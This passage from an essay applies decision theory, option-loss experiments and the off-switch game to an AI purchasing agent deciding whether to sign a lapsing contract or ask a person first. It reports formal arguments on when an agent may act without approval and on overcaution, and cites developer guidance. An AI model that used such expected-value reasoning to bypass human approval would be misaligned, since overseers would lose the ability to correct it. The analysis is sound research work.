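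In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2002) consider a firm that must build a factory to use a patent. It can build today, or wait one period to see whether the market booms or slumps. In a slump, the factory would not earn back its cost. More risk, meaning a wider gap between boom and slump profits around the same average, leaves the value of building today unchanged and raises the value of waiting, because a firm that waits builds only in a boom. More ambiguity about the chance of a boom lowers both values, but lowers the value of building today more. Both risk and ambiguity therefore make the firm more likely to wait, although risk raises the patent's value and ambiguity lowers it.

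The software contract works in the same way. If *p* is the chance that the contract is good and *q* is the chance that the offer survives, signing today is worth 200*p* − 100 and waiting for the compatibility report is worth 100*pq*. With *p* = 0.6, the agent should sign if *q* is below 1/3. Suppose the agent knows only that *p* lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and plans for 0.55. The value of signing drops from 20 to 10, while the value of waiting drops only from 60*q* to 55*q*. The agent should now sign only if *q* is below 0.18, so ambiguity has made it willing to run a greater risk of losing the offer.

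Nishimura and Ozaki assume that the investment opportunity does not disappear immediately. If the vendor's offer closes tonight, waiting is worth nothing, and the agent compares signing with zero. It still signs if the lowest plausible chance is 0.55, but refuses if that chance is below 0.5. An agent that judges options by their worst case will therefore accept a known offer in an uncertain market but turn down an uncertain contract when the alternative is to change nothing, even if both close on the same evening.

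*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) brings the search and investment results into one model. In it, the effect of ambiguity depends on whether acting or waiting leaves the agent with more of it. In one example, an investor can pay 145 for a project whose value has just risen to 150, for a sure gain of 5. Next period the value will rise to 225 or fall to 75, and money received then counts for only a fifth as much. If the probability of a rise is 1/2, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × (225 − 145) = 8, so the investor waits. If the probability might be 1/2 or 1/4, an investor who assumes the worst case values waiting at only 4 and takes the 5. But if the project's profits remain ambiguous after the investor has paid, more ambiguity can delay the investment instead.

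The model also covers a firm deciding whether to close. If the firm knows what it would get by closing, ambiguity about its own market makes it close sooner. Ambiguity about what its assets or its next business would bring keeps it open longer.

In the extreme case, where the investor considers any distribution of future profits possible, the option to wait has no value. The investor then follows the ordinary NPV rule, using the worst case for any profits that remain uncertain. The same rule applies when *q* = 0. An agent this averse to ambiguity would give up the benefit of waiting even when the vendor would keep the offer open.

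### Learning for too long, or stopping too soon

Ambiguity also affects how long an agent should investigate before it acts. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied the choice between paying for more evidence and stopping to decide. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) analyzes this choice for a decision maker who has a range of starting probabilities, updates each by Bayes' rule, and always plans for the worst case.

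Suppose an agent has to repair a server. The cause is either a corrupted file or a failing disk, and the agent can carry out only one repair. The right repair is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Each hour spent searching the logs subtracts 0.05 from the payoff. If the file is corrupted, the agent will find proof of it after two hours on average. If the disk is failing, the agent will never find proof of either cause in the logs.

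An agent that starts by giving each cause a 50% chance should search until the chance of a corrupted file falls to 10%, when another hour of searching has no net benefit. If the agent finds no proof, it reaches that point after 4.4 hours and replaces the disk.

Now suppose the starting chance of a corrupted file could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. After 4.4 hours without proof, a chance that started at 50% has fallen to 10%, but one that started at 70% is still about 21%. Replacing the disk looks worst if the chance started at 70%, so the agent keeps searching until that chance also falls to 10%, which takes 6.1 hours in total.

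At the beginning, the worst case is instead the low figure, which makes searching look bad because the search is futile if the disk is failing. Judged from the start, the best plan is to stop after 4.2 hours, but the agent won't keep to it because its worst case will have changed by then. If the agent foresees this, it has a reason to stop before the long search gets going. In the solution that Auster and colleagues derive, it may stop at random during an early stretch. With these numbers, that stretch runs from about 0.6 to 1.9 hours, and an agent without proof has a 14% chance of replacing the disk during it.

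More ambiguity makes the earliest possible stopping time earlier and the latest one later. An agent that doesn't foresee its own later choices errs only by searching for too long. Auster and colleagues find a similar pattern when evidence arrives gradually instead of as a single piece of proof.

Even when an agent's plans stay consistent over time, more ambiguity can make it choose sooner. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), more ambiguity leads to more sampling up to a threshold, beyond which the agent chooses immediately without learning anything.

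In the server example, both repairs stay available however long the agent takes. If the agent were instead checking an offer that had a 10% chance of lapsing each hour, an offer still open at the start of the extra 1.7 hours of searching would have about a 16% chance of lapsing before the end. A time limit of 4.2 hours, set in advance, would prevent both the long search and the early guess, and would also be the better plan by the agent's own standard at the start.

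### Building an agent to be risk-averse

A designer who wants a purchasing agent to make fewer risky commitments might make it more risk-averse. The agent in the middle row of the table, for example, values an even chance of 0 or 1 at 0.28. In both decisions below, 1 stands for $100,000.

- With one vendor left to approach, the agent has an offer worth 0.45 that closes tonight. An agent that went by averages would decline it, because the last draw is worth 0.48. The risk-averse agent values the draw at 0.40 and accepts.
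- The non-refundable contract, with its 60% chance of gaining $100,000 and 40% chance of losing as much, also closes tonight. An agent that went by averages would sign. The risk-averse agent values the contract at about −$56,000 and refuses.

The same setting moves the agent towards the result it can be sure of in both cases. In the search, that result is the offer in hand, so the agent is quicker to accept, while in the contract it is the company's present position, so the agent is quicker to refuse.

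Accepting early may be what the company wants. If it can't pay its staff without a new payroll system, an adequate offer tonight is worth more than a slightly better result on average from searching longer. But if the designer worries that the agent will sign something ruinous, a limit on possible losses seems a better tool than general risk aversion. For example, the agent might need approval for any contract that could lose the company more than $50,000. That would stop it from signing the risky contract on its own, without making it settle for less when it searches among safe offers.

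A further weakness of a worst-case rule is that its results depend on which distributions the agent regards as plausible, however unlikely they are. In the search where the chance of a useful service was 1/4 or 3/4, adding 1/8 as a third possibility lowers the reservation value from 0.60 to 0.20. A vendor could exploit this by raising doubts about the rest of the market, and a competitor could make the agent refuse that vendor's contract by raising doubts about whether the product works. Each would only have to show that the agent couldn't rule out the bad case, even if it was unlikely. The designer should therefore decide in advance what evidence the agent needs before it treats a distribution as plausible, and should not let it rely on the word of a seller who stands to gain.

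## How people and language models treat disappearing options

In the models so far, an option was worth only what the agent could expect to gain by having it. People may also dislike losing an option, even one they would never use. Either motive can lead someone to pay to keep an option open, so it is hard to tell the motive from the payment alone. It makes sense for the purchasing agent to pay a deposit of up to 40 to hold the original contract until the compatibility report comes out, because waiting is worth 60 and signing today is worth 20. A deposit would be wasted on a contract that the company would turn down whatever the report showed.

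### The door game

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tried to separate these motives with a computer game. A player has a fixed number of clicks, usually 100, and three doors, each leading to a different room. Each click inside a room pays a few cents, drawn at random. Clicking another door moves the player to that room but pays nothing, so every switch costs one payment.

For some players, the doors were permanent. For the others, each click shrank the two doors not in use by a fifteenth of their original width, so a door ignored for 15 clicks vanished for good. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

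The first experiment had 157 players. All three rooms paid 3¢ a click on average and differed only in how much the payments varied. Players with vanishing doors switched rooms 16.7 times on average, and players with permanent doors switched 7.5 times. Those with vanishing doors gave up 14% of what they could have earned by staying in one room, compared with 8% for those with permanent doors.

Shin and Ariely acknowledge that the players may not have made a mistake, because they did not know what the rooms paid. Someone who is still comparing rooms has a good reason to keep them all available. The next three experiments tested this explanation and several others.

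*Lack of information.* In the second experiment, which had 105 players, some got 50 practice clicks first and others learned in advance that all three rooms paid the same on average. A player who knows this and cares only about average earnings has no reason to switch. Players with vanishing doors still switched more than players with permanent doors, and the extra information did not measurably narrow the gap. They also kept returning to their least-visited room until about the 27th of their 50 clicks, while players with permanent doors dropped a room by about the 10th. But each of the six groups had only about 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of information.

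Players might not have thought of a lost click as a cost. In the third experiment, 86 people played after 100 practice clicks, and some of them also paid a visible charge of 3¢ per switch. The charge reduced switching somewhat, but players with vanishing doors still switched 13.3 times on average, compared with 5.4 for the rest. Shin and Ariely say the charge doubled the cost of a switch. However, they list the average payment in this experiment as 10¢ a click, so the charge would have raised the cost by only 30%, and the test was probably weaker than they suggest.

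In the last experiment, 91 people played with rooms that paid 2.5¢, 3¢ and 3.5¢ on average, so they had a reason to prefer one room. Some of the players whose doors vanished could press a button to bring a lost door back, either for free or for a fee.

| What happened to neglected doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| They stayed open | 6.1 |
| They vanished for good | 12.8 |
| They vanished, but the player could restore them free | 10.4 |
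| They vanished, but the player could restore them for 6¢ | 13.0 |
| They vanished, but the player could restore them for 30¢ | 12.1 |

The third row is the most informative. Its players could restore a door at no cost, so they had full recall and gave up nothing by letting a door vanish. They still switched significantly more than players with permanent doors, and about as much as those who stood to lose a door forever. Shin and Ariely conclude that players were mainly avoiding the unpleasantness of seeing an option disappear. This seems the best reading, but it rests on groups of roughly 20 people, and players who forgot they could restore doors would have behaved the same way.

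### Later versions of the game

Other researchers have found the same effect, and conditions that make it larger or smaller. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When the doors could vanish and all gave the same number of points on average, players typically still had four to six at the end. When the doors instead averaged 1, 3 or 5 points a click, players kept only one to three. Each group had only eight people, but the difference suggests that people find it much easier to let an option go when they can see that it is worse.

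How players respond to the threat of losing options also depends on how they expect their current option to change. *Foraging for Alternatives* (Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer, 2014) had 63 students play slot machines in three imaginary casinos. The longer a player stayed at a machine, the more it supposedly paid in one casino and the less it paid in another, while machines in the third supposedly did not change. In fact, staying had no effect on payments in any of them. In the casino with supposedly stable machines, the threat of losing a room raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The increase was larger in the casino where students expected payments to fall, which makes sense because someone whose current option is getting worse will soon need another. The extra switching did not help students find better machines, since average winnings per play were about the same with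 and without the threat.

The largest of these studies, *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018), recruited 700 people online. Players chose 50 times among six options, and in some versions the payoffs drifted over time. When options could vanish, a counter beside each one showed how many choices remained before it did. Navarro and colleagues compared the players with a standard learning model that updates its estimate of each option after every payoff and tends to choose whichever looks best. When options were permanent, the model very closely predicted how often people made good choices. When options could vanish, people still had three or four of the six at the end, while the model had one or two.

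People also did worse in absolute terms. By the end of the fixed-payoff version of the first experiment, players chose one of the two best options 96% of the time if options were permanent, but only 82% if they could vanish. Some of this drop is hard to avoid, because a good option may disappear before the player learns how good it is, and the model's results fell too. Players earned a flat $1.70 regardless of their score, so poor choices didn't reduce their pay.

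It is unclear how much of the difference between people and the model is a mistake. The model doesn't use the counters, so it never picks an option just to keep it available for later. Navarro and colleagues suggest that keeping more options than you can see a use for may be a sensible hedge if you know you can't plan very far ahead. But this doesn't easily explain why players were more drawn to an option as its counter fell from 15 to 11, when it was in no danger of vanishing soon.

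In games like these, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can therefore calculate how much a habit reduces a player's total. That calculation isn't possible where nobody knows the payoffs, so we can't infer from the games how much caution is right there. Visiting a room just to keep it open is wasteful when all the rooms have the same payoffs and always will. But the same habit, in the form of keeping in touch with a second supplier, might help a company if its first supplier later fails.

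The door game also differs from a now-or-never offer in that a player can keep a door open without committing to it. Shin and Ariely suspect that dislike of losing options helps sellers of extended warranties and rafting-trip photographs, whose customers know they won't get another chance to buy, but they did not test the idea. If it is right, this dislike would make buyers *less* cautious about irreversible purchases, and now-or-never offers would work even on people who have nothing to gain from accepting.

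### Stopping too early, with and without recall

This dislike might also help explain why people in experiments often accept too soon when declined offers disappear. It can't be the whole explanation, because people also accept too soon when they can go back to earlier offers.

In experiments published in 1997 and 2000 on the secretary problem, where a declined option can't be taken later, Seale and Rapoport found that people tend to stop earlier than the best rule would. Practice did not seem to help. *Learning To Stop Searching*, by Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, lists several earlier studies that found no sign of learning, including one that offered players detailed feedback and money. But the thousands of players in their own study improved quickly over repeated games, so early stopping may be partly a beginner's error.

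However, people don't always stop too soon. *Consumer Sequential Search* describes an experiment in which a shopper looks for the best item in a fixed set and can return to an earlier item with a known probability of success, similar to the survival probability *q*. Compared with the best rule, people searched too little when looking was free and too much when each look had a cost. The proposed explanation is that people react to short-term patterns in the sequence of items, which the best rule ignores. An agent that copied human searchers would therefore not consistently stop too early.

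#### A search where nothing disappears

Bhatia, He and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Models of Optimal Sequential Search with Recall*, examined why people stop searching early in a task with full recall, where earlier options remain available. They analysed data from 92 people in two studies. Each person played 80 rounds with 35 closed boxes, each holding between 100 and 999 gems, with every number equally likely. Opening a box cost between 1 and 50 gems, depending on the round. Players could stop at any time and choose any box. At the end, they received 1¢ per gem for one randomly chosen round.

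To earn the most on average, a player should keep opening boxes until one holds at least a set amount, called the reservation value. If a box costs 10 gems to open, that amount is 866 gems. Across all the costs, a player following this rule would open about 10.3 boxes per round. Players opened 3.9 on average in the first study and 3.4 in the second, and earned 9% to 10% less than they would have by following the rule. They stopped before reaching the reservation value in 53% of rounds in the first study and 60% in the second, and kept searching after reaching it in only 3% and 2%.

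Most players seemed to use a threshold, but a lower one. In 86% of rounds they chose the last box they had opened, as a searcher with a fixed threshold would. Bhatia and colleagues found that dislike of risk, the mental effort of opening another box, and random error could together account for the lower thresholds. In their full model, the effort was equivalent to a cost of about 3¢ a box for the typical player in the first study and 5¢ in the second.

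Random error leads to early stopping even if players are equally likely to err in either direction, because stopping by mistake ends the search and continuing by mistake doesn't. Suppose a player aims to stop at 900 gems or more but does the opposite of what they intend a quarter of the time. Only one box in nine holds that many. At each box, the player has a 22% chance of stopping by mistake and an 8% chance of stopping correctly, so most searches end with a box that the player meant to turn down.

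The role of risk aversion is less certain. It barely changed the reservation value in the data-service search with recall. Its effect is larger in this model, partly because the model transforms costs separately from rewards. The model values a reward of *x* gems at *x*<sup>α</sup>, where α is about 0.89 for the typical player, and applies the same formula to the cost of opening a box. A cost of 10 gems then matters as much as a difference of about 18 gems between two rewards near 870. Some of what the model counts as risk aversion is therefore a higher effective cost of searching.

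Bhatia and colleagues say they can't accurately measure how much each cause contributes, because risk aversion and effort both lower the threshold. They also cite an experiment by Schunk and Winter in which people's choices between lotteries did not predict how they searched, and reply that people's attitudes to risk may differ between kinds of task. If so, a measure of someone's risk aversion in one task would also be a poor guide to how they will search in another.

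#### Offers with unknown odds

Asano and colleagues tested whether ambiguity makes people accept an offer sooner, as Nishimura and Ozaki's theory predicts. In their experiment, 44 students at Osaka University played search games of up to 20 rounds, with each offer worth between 1 and 3,000 points. Students could not return to an offer they had declined, and continuing cost them nothing. In some games they knew that every value was equally likely, while in others they knew only the range and that the odds might change from round to round. The computer used the same odds in both kinds of game, so any difference in how long students searched should have come from what they knew.

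Students searched for 6.8 rounds on average when they knew the odds and 5.6 when they didn't, according to the 2014 version of the paper. Someone who knew the odds and wanted to maximize their average winnings would search for about eight rounds, so the students stopped somewhat early even when they knew the odds. The difference between the two kinds of game was only marginally significant (p = 0.06) once Asano and colleagues accounted for differences between students and for what each had won in the previous game.

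Students also played games in which they set reservation values for all 20 rounds in advance. Across all the students, ambiguity had no clear effect on these values. Asano and colleagues then kept only the sets of values that matched the same student's actual choices in the other games, which left 16 of 44 sets for known odds and 20 of 44 for unknown odds. In these, ambiguity lowered the reservation value by about 54 points on average, less than 2% of the range.

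The effect was much larger near the end of the search. In round 18, with two draws left, the consistent students' average reservation value was 1,848 when they knew the odds and 1,532 when they didn't. The first figure is close to 1,875, the best value for someone maximizing their average payoff. But this round had the largest gap, and dropping more than half of the data makes a chance result more likely. The experiment therefore offers only a little support for the theory.

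### Testing language models

None of these experiments tested a language model, so they are weak evidence about how an AI purchasing agent would behave. People seem to stop early partly because looking at more offers takes effort, which may not deter a model. But a model might have picked up human reactions to deadlines from its training text. Finding out whether either is true requires testing models directly.

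One way to do this is to use the contract with the data-service vendor. A tester could take the version where a bad contract loses 160, which isn't worth signing even under a deadline. The tester would offer it to an agent many times, sometimes saying that the offer closes tonight and sometimes that it will stay open until the report comes out. If the agent signed more often under the deadline, it would be making the mistake that Shin and Ariely suspect rafting customers make.

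With the original loss of 100, the same test would not reveal a mistake, because signing more often under a real deadline would be the right response. A tester who used only this contract could easily mistake good judgement for fear of missing out.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) examined whether shopping agents favour the first proposal they receive, and tests of this kind have a similar problem. An agent might take the first proposal because it expects to lose it, because looking at more proposals takes time or money, or because it gives too much weight to whatever comes first. To tell these apart, a tester would have to vary whether the first proposal stays open, how much time or money it takes to see another, and the order in which the same proposals arrive. The tester would also need to repeat the comparison on later models, which may not have the same habit.

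## Asking a person while the offer may lapse

So far the purchasing agent has learned about the contract from a compatibility report, but often a person at the company already knows what the agent needs to find out. The head of IT might know that the data service won't work with the company's systems, or that the company plans to replace those systems next year. The third kind of caution is to hand the decision to this person, but the vendor may withdraw the offer before they decide.

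### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would let a person turn it off. In its model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. Let *U* be what the human would gain from an action the robot is considering. The robot has three moves.

- It can act at once, which gives the human *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which gives the human 0.
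- It can propose the act and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for *U*, or switches it off, for 0.

A rational human will allow the act only when it does her some good, so proposing it is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Acting without asking is worth E[*U*], and not acting is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that proposing is never worse than the better of these, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The robot learns the sign of *U* from her decision before anything irreversible has happened, so the proof is essentially the same as the proof that free information can't make a decision worse.

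For the software contract, proposing is worth 60 and signing is worth 20, as with the compatibility report. The gain from asking, which the paper calls Δ, is 40.

This gain requires the human's answer to depend on *U*. Suppose a manager approves 60% of requests without reading them. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 20 = 12, which is less than signing. Likewise, a robot has no reason to preserve an off switch that someone presses at random.

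The gain also depends on the robot's uncertainty about *U*. If its beliefs follow a bell curve, Δ grows as the curve gets wider and shrinks as the average moves away from zero in either direction. A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by asking. But in the paper's simulations, a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful to the human. The loss is larger when the robot has more acts to choose from, because the excess uncertainty makes it worse at picking which one to propose.

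### When the answer takes time

Nothing lapses in the published game while the human makes up her mind, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave decisions that unfold over time to future work. But it is easy to extend their model. Let *q* be the chance that the act is still possible when the answer arrives, and suppose this chance is the same for good and bad acts. As with the report, the value of waiting is then multiplied by *q*, so the robot should ask only if

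*q* × E[max(*U*, 0)] > max(E[*U*], 0).

For the contract this means 60*q* > 20, which gives the same threshold of 1/3 as waiting for the report.

Here *q* depends on how quickly the person replies as well as on the vendor. Suppose the offer has a 10% chance of lapsing each hour. Its chance of surviving falls to 1/3 after about 10 hours, so the agent should ask if it expects an answer sooner than that, as it would from a manager who replies within the hour. If the agent finds the offer at six in the evening and the manager won't read the message until nine the next morning, the offer has only a 21% chance of lasting, and the agent would do better on average to sign. If the chance of lapsing is 30% each hour, asking is better only when the agent expects an answer within about three hours.

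The result is different for an act that looks bad on average, such as the version of the contract that could lose 160. If asking is free, it is still worth 60*q*, which is better than refusing whenever *q* is positive. If the manager's time costs the company 3, the agent should ask only if *q* is above 0.05, and otherwise it should refuse. So a vanishing offer can justify acting without permission only if the agent already expects the act to do some good.

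#### If the deadline is known

The formula applies to an offer that may vanish without warning. If the agent knows that the offer closes at midnight, it can ask straight away and wait until just before midnight for a reply. The value of doing so depends on what the agent may do if nobody answers. Let *r* be the chance that the manager replies in time.

If the agent may then sign on its own judgement, asking is worth 60*r* + 20(1 − *r*). This is more than 20 whenever *r* is above zero, so the agent should ask first. If the agent may not sign without approval, asking is worth 60*r*, and the company would do better to let it sign immediately if *r* is below 1/3.

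If silence counts as permission, a vendor who would rather the manager didn't look at the contract can send it late on a Friday night with a midnight deadline. This rule is safest when the agent has a good independent reason to think the timing is innocent, for example because the vendor published the deadline weeks ago.

### People who answer wrongly

A robot that accounts for human error has less reason to ask a person what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show her a big red off switch, because the car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and she is in no position to correct it.

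Their model of error is a human who allows the act with probability

π(*U*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)).

A larger β, measured in the units of the contract, means more mistakes, and for any β the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She judges a gain or loss of 100 correctly 88% of the time if β = 50, and 73% of the time if β = 100.

When the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking is

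Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of permission rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge, which is greater when the robot is less certain. The second is the loss her interventions would cause if they were unrelated to *U*. For the car, σ² is small and the toddler's choices hardly depend on *U*, so the second term outweighs the first.

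The extension to lapsing offers still works. If an act has a positive expected value μ and Δ is also positive, the robot should ask when

*q* > μ/(μ + Δ).

This formula doesn't require a bell curve. For the contract, where μ = 20, the table shows how the threshold changes with the person's accuracy.

| Chance that the person judges the contract correctly | Value of asking if the offer stays open | Ask if *q* is above |
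|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 50 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 35 | 0.57 |
| 60% | 20 | never |

An agent that signs every contract of this kind will be right 60% of the time, so it gains nothing by asking someone who is right no more often than that. For the contract that could lose 160, asking is still better than refusing at any positive *q*, provided the person is right more than about 52% of the time.

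A faster answer may be less accurate. Suppose a manager who has a day to look into the contract is right 90% of the time, but the offer has a 50% chance of lasting the day. Asking is then worth 25. If the agent requests an answer within the hour, suppose the manager is right only 75% of the time, but the offer has a 95% chance of surviving. Asking is then worth about 33, so the quick answer is better. But if hurrying reduced the manager's accuracy to 60%, the quick answer would be worth 19, and the agent would do about as well to sign without asking.

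#### A robot that learns what the person likes

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the human tells the robot something about her preferences. In the paper's running example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from these choices and then decides whether to make a new recipe, leave things as they are, or defer to her. As in the original game, if she makes mistakes, deferring can be the robot's best choice only when it is uncertain of her tastes, though uncertainty may not be sufficient.

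They also simulated 1,000 people, each of whom gave the robot 30 slightly unreliable comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. The setting is simple, but a purchasing agent could have the same problem. If it reduces its evidence to one estimate of the contract's value and doesn't record how uncertain that estimate is, it can't tell when asking would help.

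Benavoli and colleagues then add a penalty for each message. A robot with no uncertainty now never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because it would be penalised for requesting an answer it thinks it knows. They conclude that people who want to keep the off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for sending messages. The risk that an offer will lapse acts much like this penalty, so a company that wants its agent to ask should also make sure somebody answers promptly.

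### Learning from a mentor

An agent that asked about every purchase would save the company little work. It would be more useful if it learned from the answers and gradually asked less. But it has to avoid serious mistakes while learning, and most theories of learning by trial and error don't guarantee that it will.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty. An agent must choose between two actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the agent can't observe beforehand which action is which and can't switch after choosing.

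*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes the two usual ways around this problem. Some researchers assume that the environment contains no traps, meaning states that permanently ruin the agent's prospects. Others return the agent to the start after each attempt, or judge it in a way that ignores the damage it has already done. Algorithms that rely on these assumptions explore at random, and Kosoy points out that they eventually fall into every trap they encounter. This may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot.

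#### What the proofs show

Kosoy's solution is to give the agent an advisor. In each round the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor and watches what it does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action, but it doesn't otherwise have to be very good.

The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and drops those that become too improbable. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might have taken it too. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. Since the advisor never enters traps, any action the agent takes itself is safe if the true hypothesis is still on the list.

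Kosoy proves that the agent's average shortfall from the best possible performance approaches zero as it plans further ahead, and that it needs to delegate only rarely. Making its planning horizon 16 times longer halves the bound on the average shortfall and only about doubles the typical number of delegations. The proof covers a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions. But a purchasing agent will hardly ever see the same contract twice, so it needs a way to apply what it has learned to new cases.

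Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow for this by assuming that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. They also use a stricter standard of success, under which the agent tries to keep the total chance of catastrophe low across all its decisions, not just the average chance per decision. They define catastrophe as any irreparable harm. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one.

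They first show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The agent can safely ask less often if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. In that case, as the number of decisions grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks.

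The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must earn high rewards as well as stay safe. A purchasing agent built this way would first choose a tentative action, such as signing. It would then look for a similar enough earlier contract that the mentor had signed. If it found one, it would sign, and if not, it would ask. It would also occasionally ask at random, to learn more about what the mentor generally does. Plaut and colleagues prove that such an agent eventually performs about as well as its mentor while asking about a shrinking share of decisions.

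That share may shrink very slowly. If a situation has *n* relevant features, the bound on the number of questions over *T* decisions grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Leaving out constant factors, the bound for a million decisions is about 32,000 questions with one feature and more than 500,000 with ten. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but it shows that an agent can, in principle, learn to manage alone in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

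#### If the answer comes too late

These guarantees also require help to arrive in time. Kosoy's advisor acts in the same round as the request. The mentor in the 2025 paper answers before the agent has to choose. Plaut and colleagues let answers arrive after the choice only in the standard version of the learning problem, where catastrophe is impossible.

If the person answers after the offer has lapsed, the consequences depend on whether the agent has something safe to do while it waits. A purchasing agent usually does, because refusing a contract leaves the company where it was. The company loses the offer, but the late answer may still help with the next one.

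Suppose the company sees 50 small contracts a year, each with the same odds and payoffs as the original, and all lapse before the manager can reply. The agent might refuse the first five and ask afterwards what the manager would have done. This costs the company 100 on average compared with signing all five. If the agent learns from the answers to recognise good contracts, each of the other 45 becomes worth 60 instead of 20, a gain of 1,800. Late answers are much less useful if the contracts have little in common, or if there will be only one.

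The problem is worse when doing nothing is also dangerous. The agent looking after a company's server couldn't safely leave a security flaw open while it waited for an engineer. If it had never seen a similar case, the mentor would have shown neither acting nor waiting to be safe, and the agent would be back in Heaven or Hell for that decision. The engineer's answer the next morning would come too late to undo a mistake, though it could keep the agent from repeating it.

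### What developers tell their agents

AI companies already give their models instructions about irreversible steps. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the assistant should take extra care with uses of a tool that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In one of its examples, a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and finds that it has deleted all the files. Answering a question first would have taken the user a few seconds, and the files would still have been there afterwards.

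Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives a similar example from business. An agent that manages expenses notices that a company is spending too much on software subscriptions. The company would probably want a person to approve before the agent cancels any of them. This is another case with a high *q*, because the company can still cancel next week, and waiting costs it only a few more days of fees.

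*Executing Actions with Care* states the underlying assumption. This web page reproduces what it presents as part of Anthropic's instructions for its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent can freely take local, reversible steps such as editing files, but should check with the user before doing anything hard to reverse, since "the cost of pausing to confirm is low". The page is an unofficial copy, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic currently tells the agent. The rule makes good sense for coding, because a database that the agent might delete will normally still be there in an hour. An agent that made the same assumption when purchasing would lose a lot of good offers.

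Anthropic's general guidance for its models places more emphasis on the drawbacks of holding back. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude not to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when asked. But they also list as a fault checking in more than necessary on simple tasks, and write that Claude should never see an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice".

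How strongly developers favor inaction depends on the kind of decision. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to build biological weapons, and Claude can always comply with all of these prohibitions by refusing. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict. These rules are sensible for rare, extreme cases, where the developer has decided in advance that acting would lead to far larger losses than doing nothing. They are little help with a software contract, where neither loss is obviously larger.

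The constitution also advises Claude to raise concerns before it begins a task, just as a surgeon with doubts about an operation should decline to start rather than stop halfway through. The purchasing agent should therefore ask about its authority to sign when it first gets the assignment. No offer is about to lapse at that point, so a slow answer does little harm. If the agent waits until it has found a good contract with six hours left, the company might lose the contract before anyone answers.

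### The case for asking and losing the offer

By the calculation above, an agent should sign without asking if the contract looks good on average and *q* is low. A company might still want it to ask, and accept that some good offers will disappear.

One reason is that the agent calculates with its own estimates. Suppose it thinks the contract has a 90% chance of being good when the real figure is 60%. It values signing at 80 and asking at 90*q*, so it will ask only if *q* is above 0.89. If the offer has an even chance of surviving, the agent signs. Signing is really worth 20, while asking would have been worth 30. The more overconfident an agent is, the less often it asks, even though it has more need of correction. A fixed rule, such as asking about every contract over a certain size, works even if the agent's confidence is misplaced.

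Agents can go wrong in this way without an obvious fault in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) notes that agents with less human oversight have more room to misread what a user wants. Askell and Carlsmith warn that plausible reasoning steps can lead Claude to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on. They add that Claude often knows little about the wider situation and may be unable to check claims or consult anyone before it acts.

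However, when *q* = 0, asking about the contract is the same as refusing it. If the agent's estimate of 60% is right, a rule that it must ask anyway costs the company 20 on average each time. The rule saves money only if the true chance of a good contract is below half. The case for asking about an offer that is certain to lapse therefore depends on how much the company distrusts the agent's estimates, and it is much weaker if the agent has a long record of accurate estimates for contracts of the same kind.

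#### Many copies, one mistake

Askell and Carlsmith also point out that many copies of Claude work at the same time, so an error can be repeated across conversations. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent, and each signs a contract with a 60% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 40% chance of losing $100,000. If the contracts are unrelated, about 600 will turn out well and 400 badly, and the companies together will gain about $20 million. If all the agents rely on the same vendor's description of the same product, the contracts will either all turn out well or all turn out badly, so there is a 60% chance that the companies together gain $100 million and a 40% chance that they lose $100 million.

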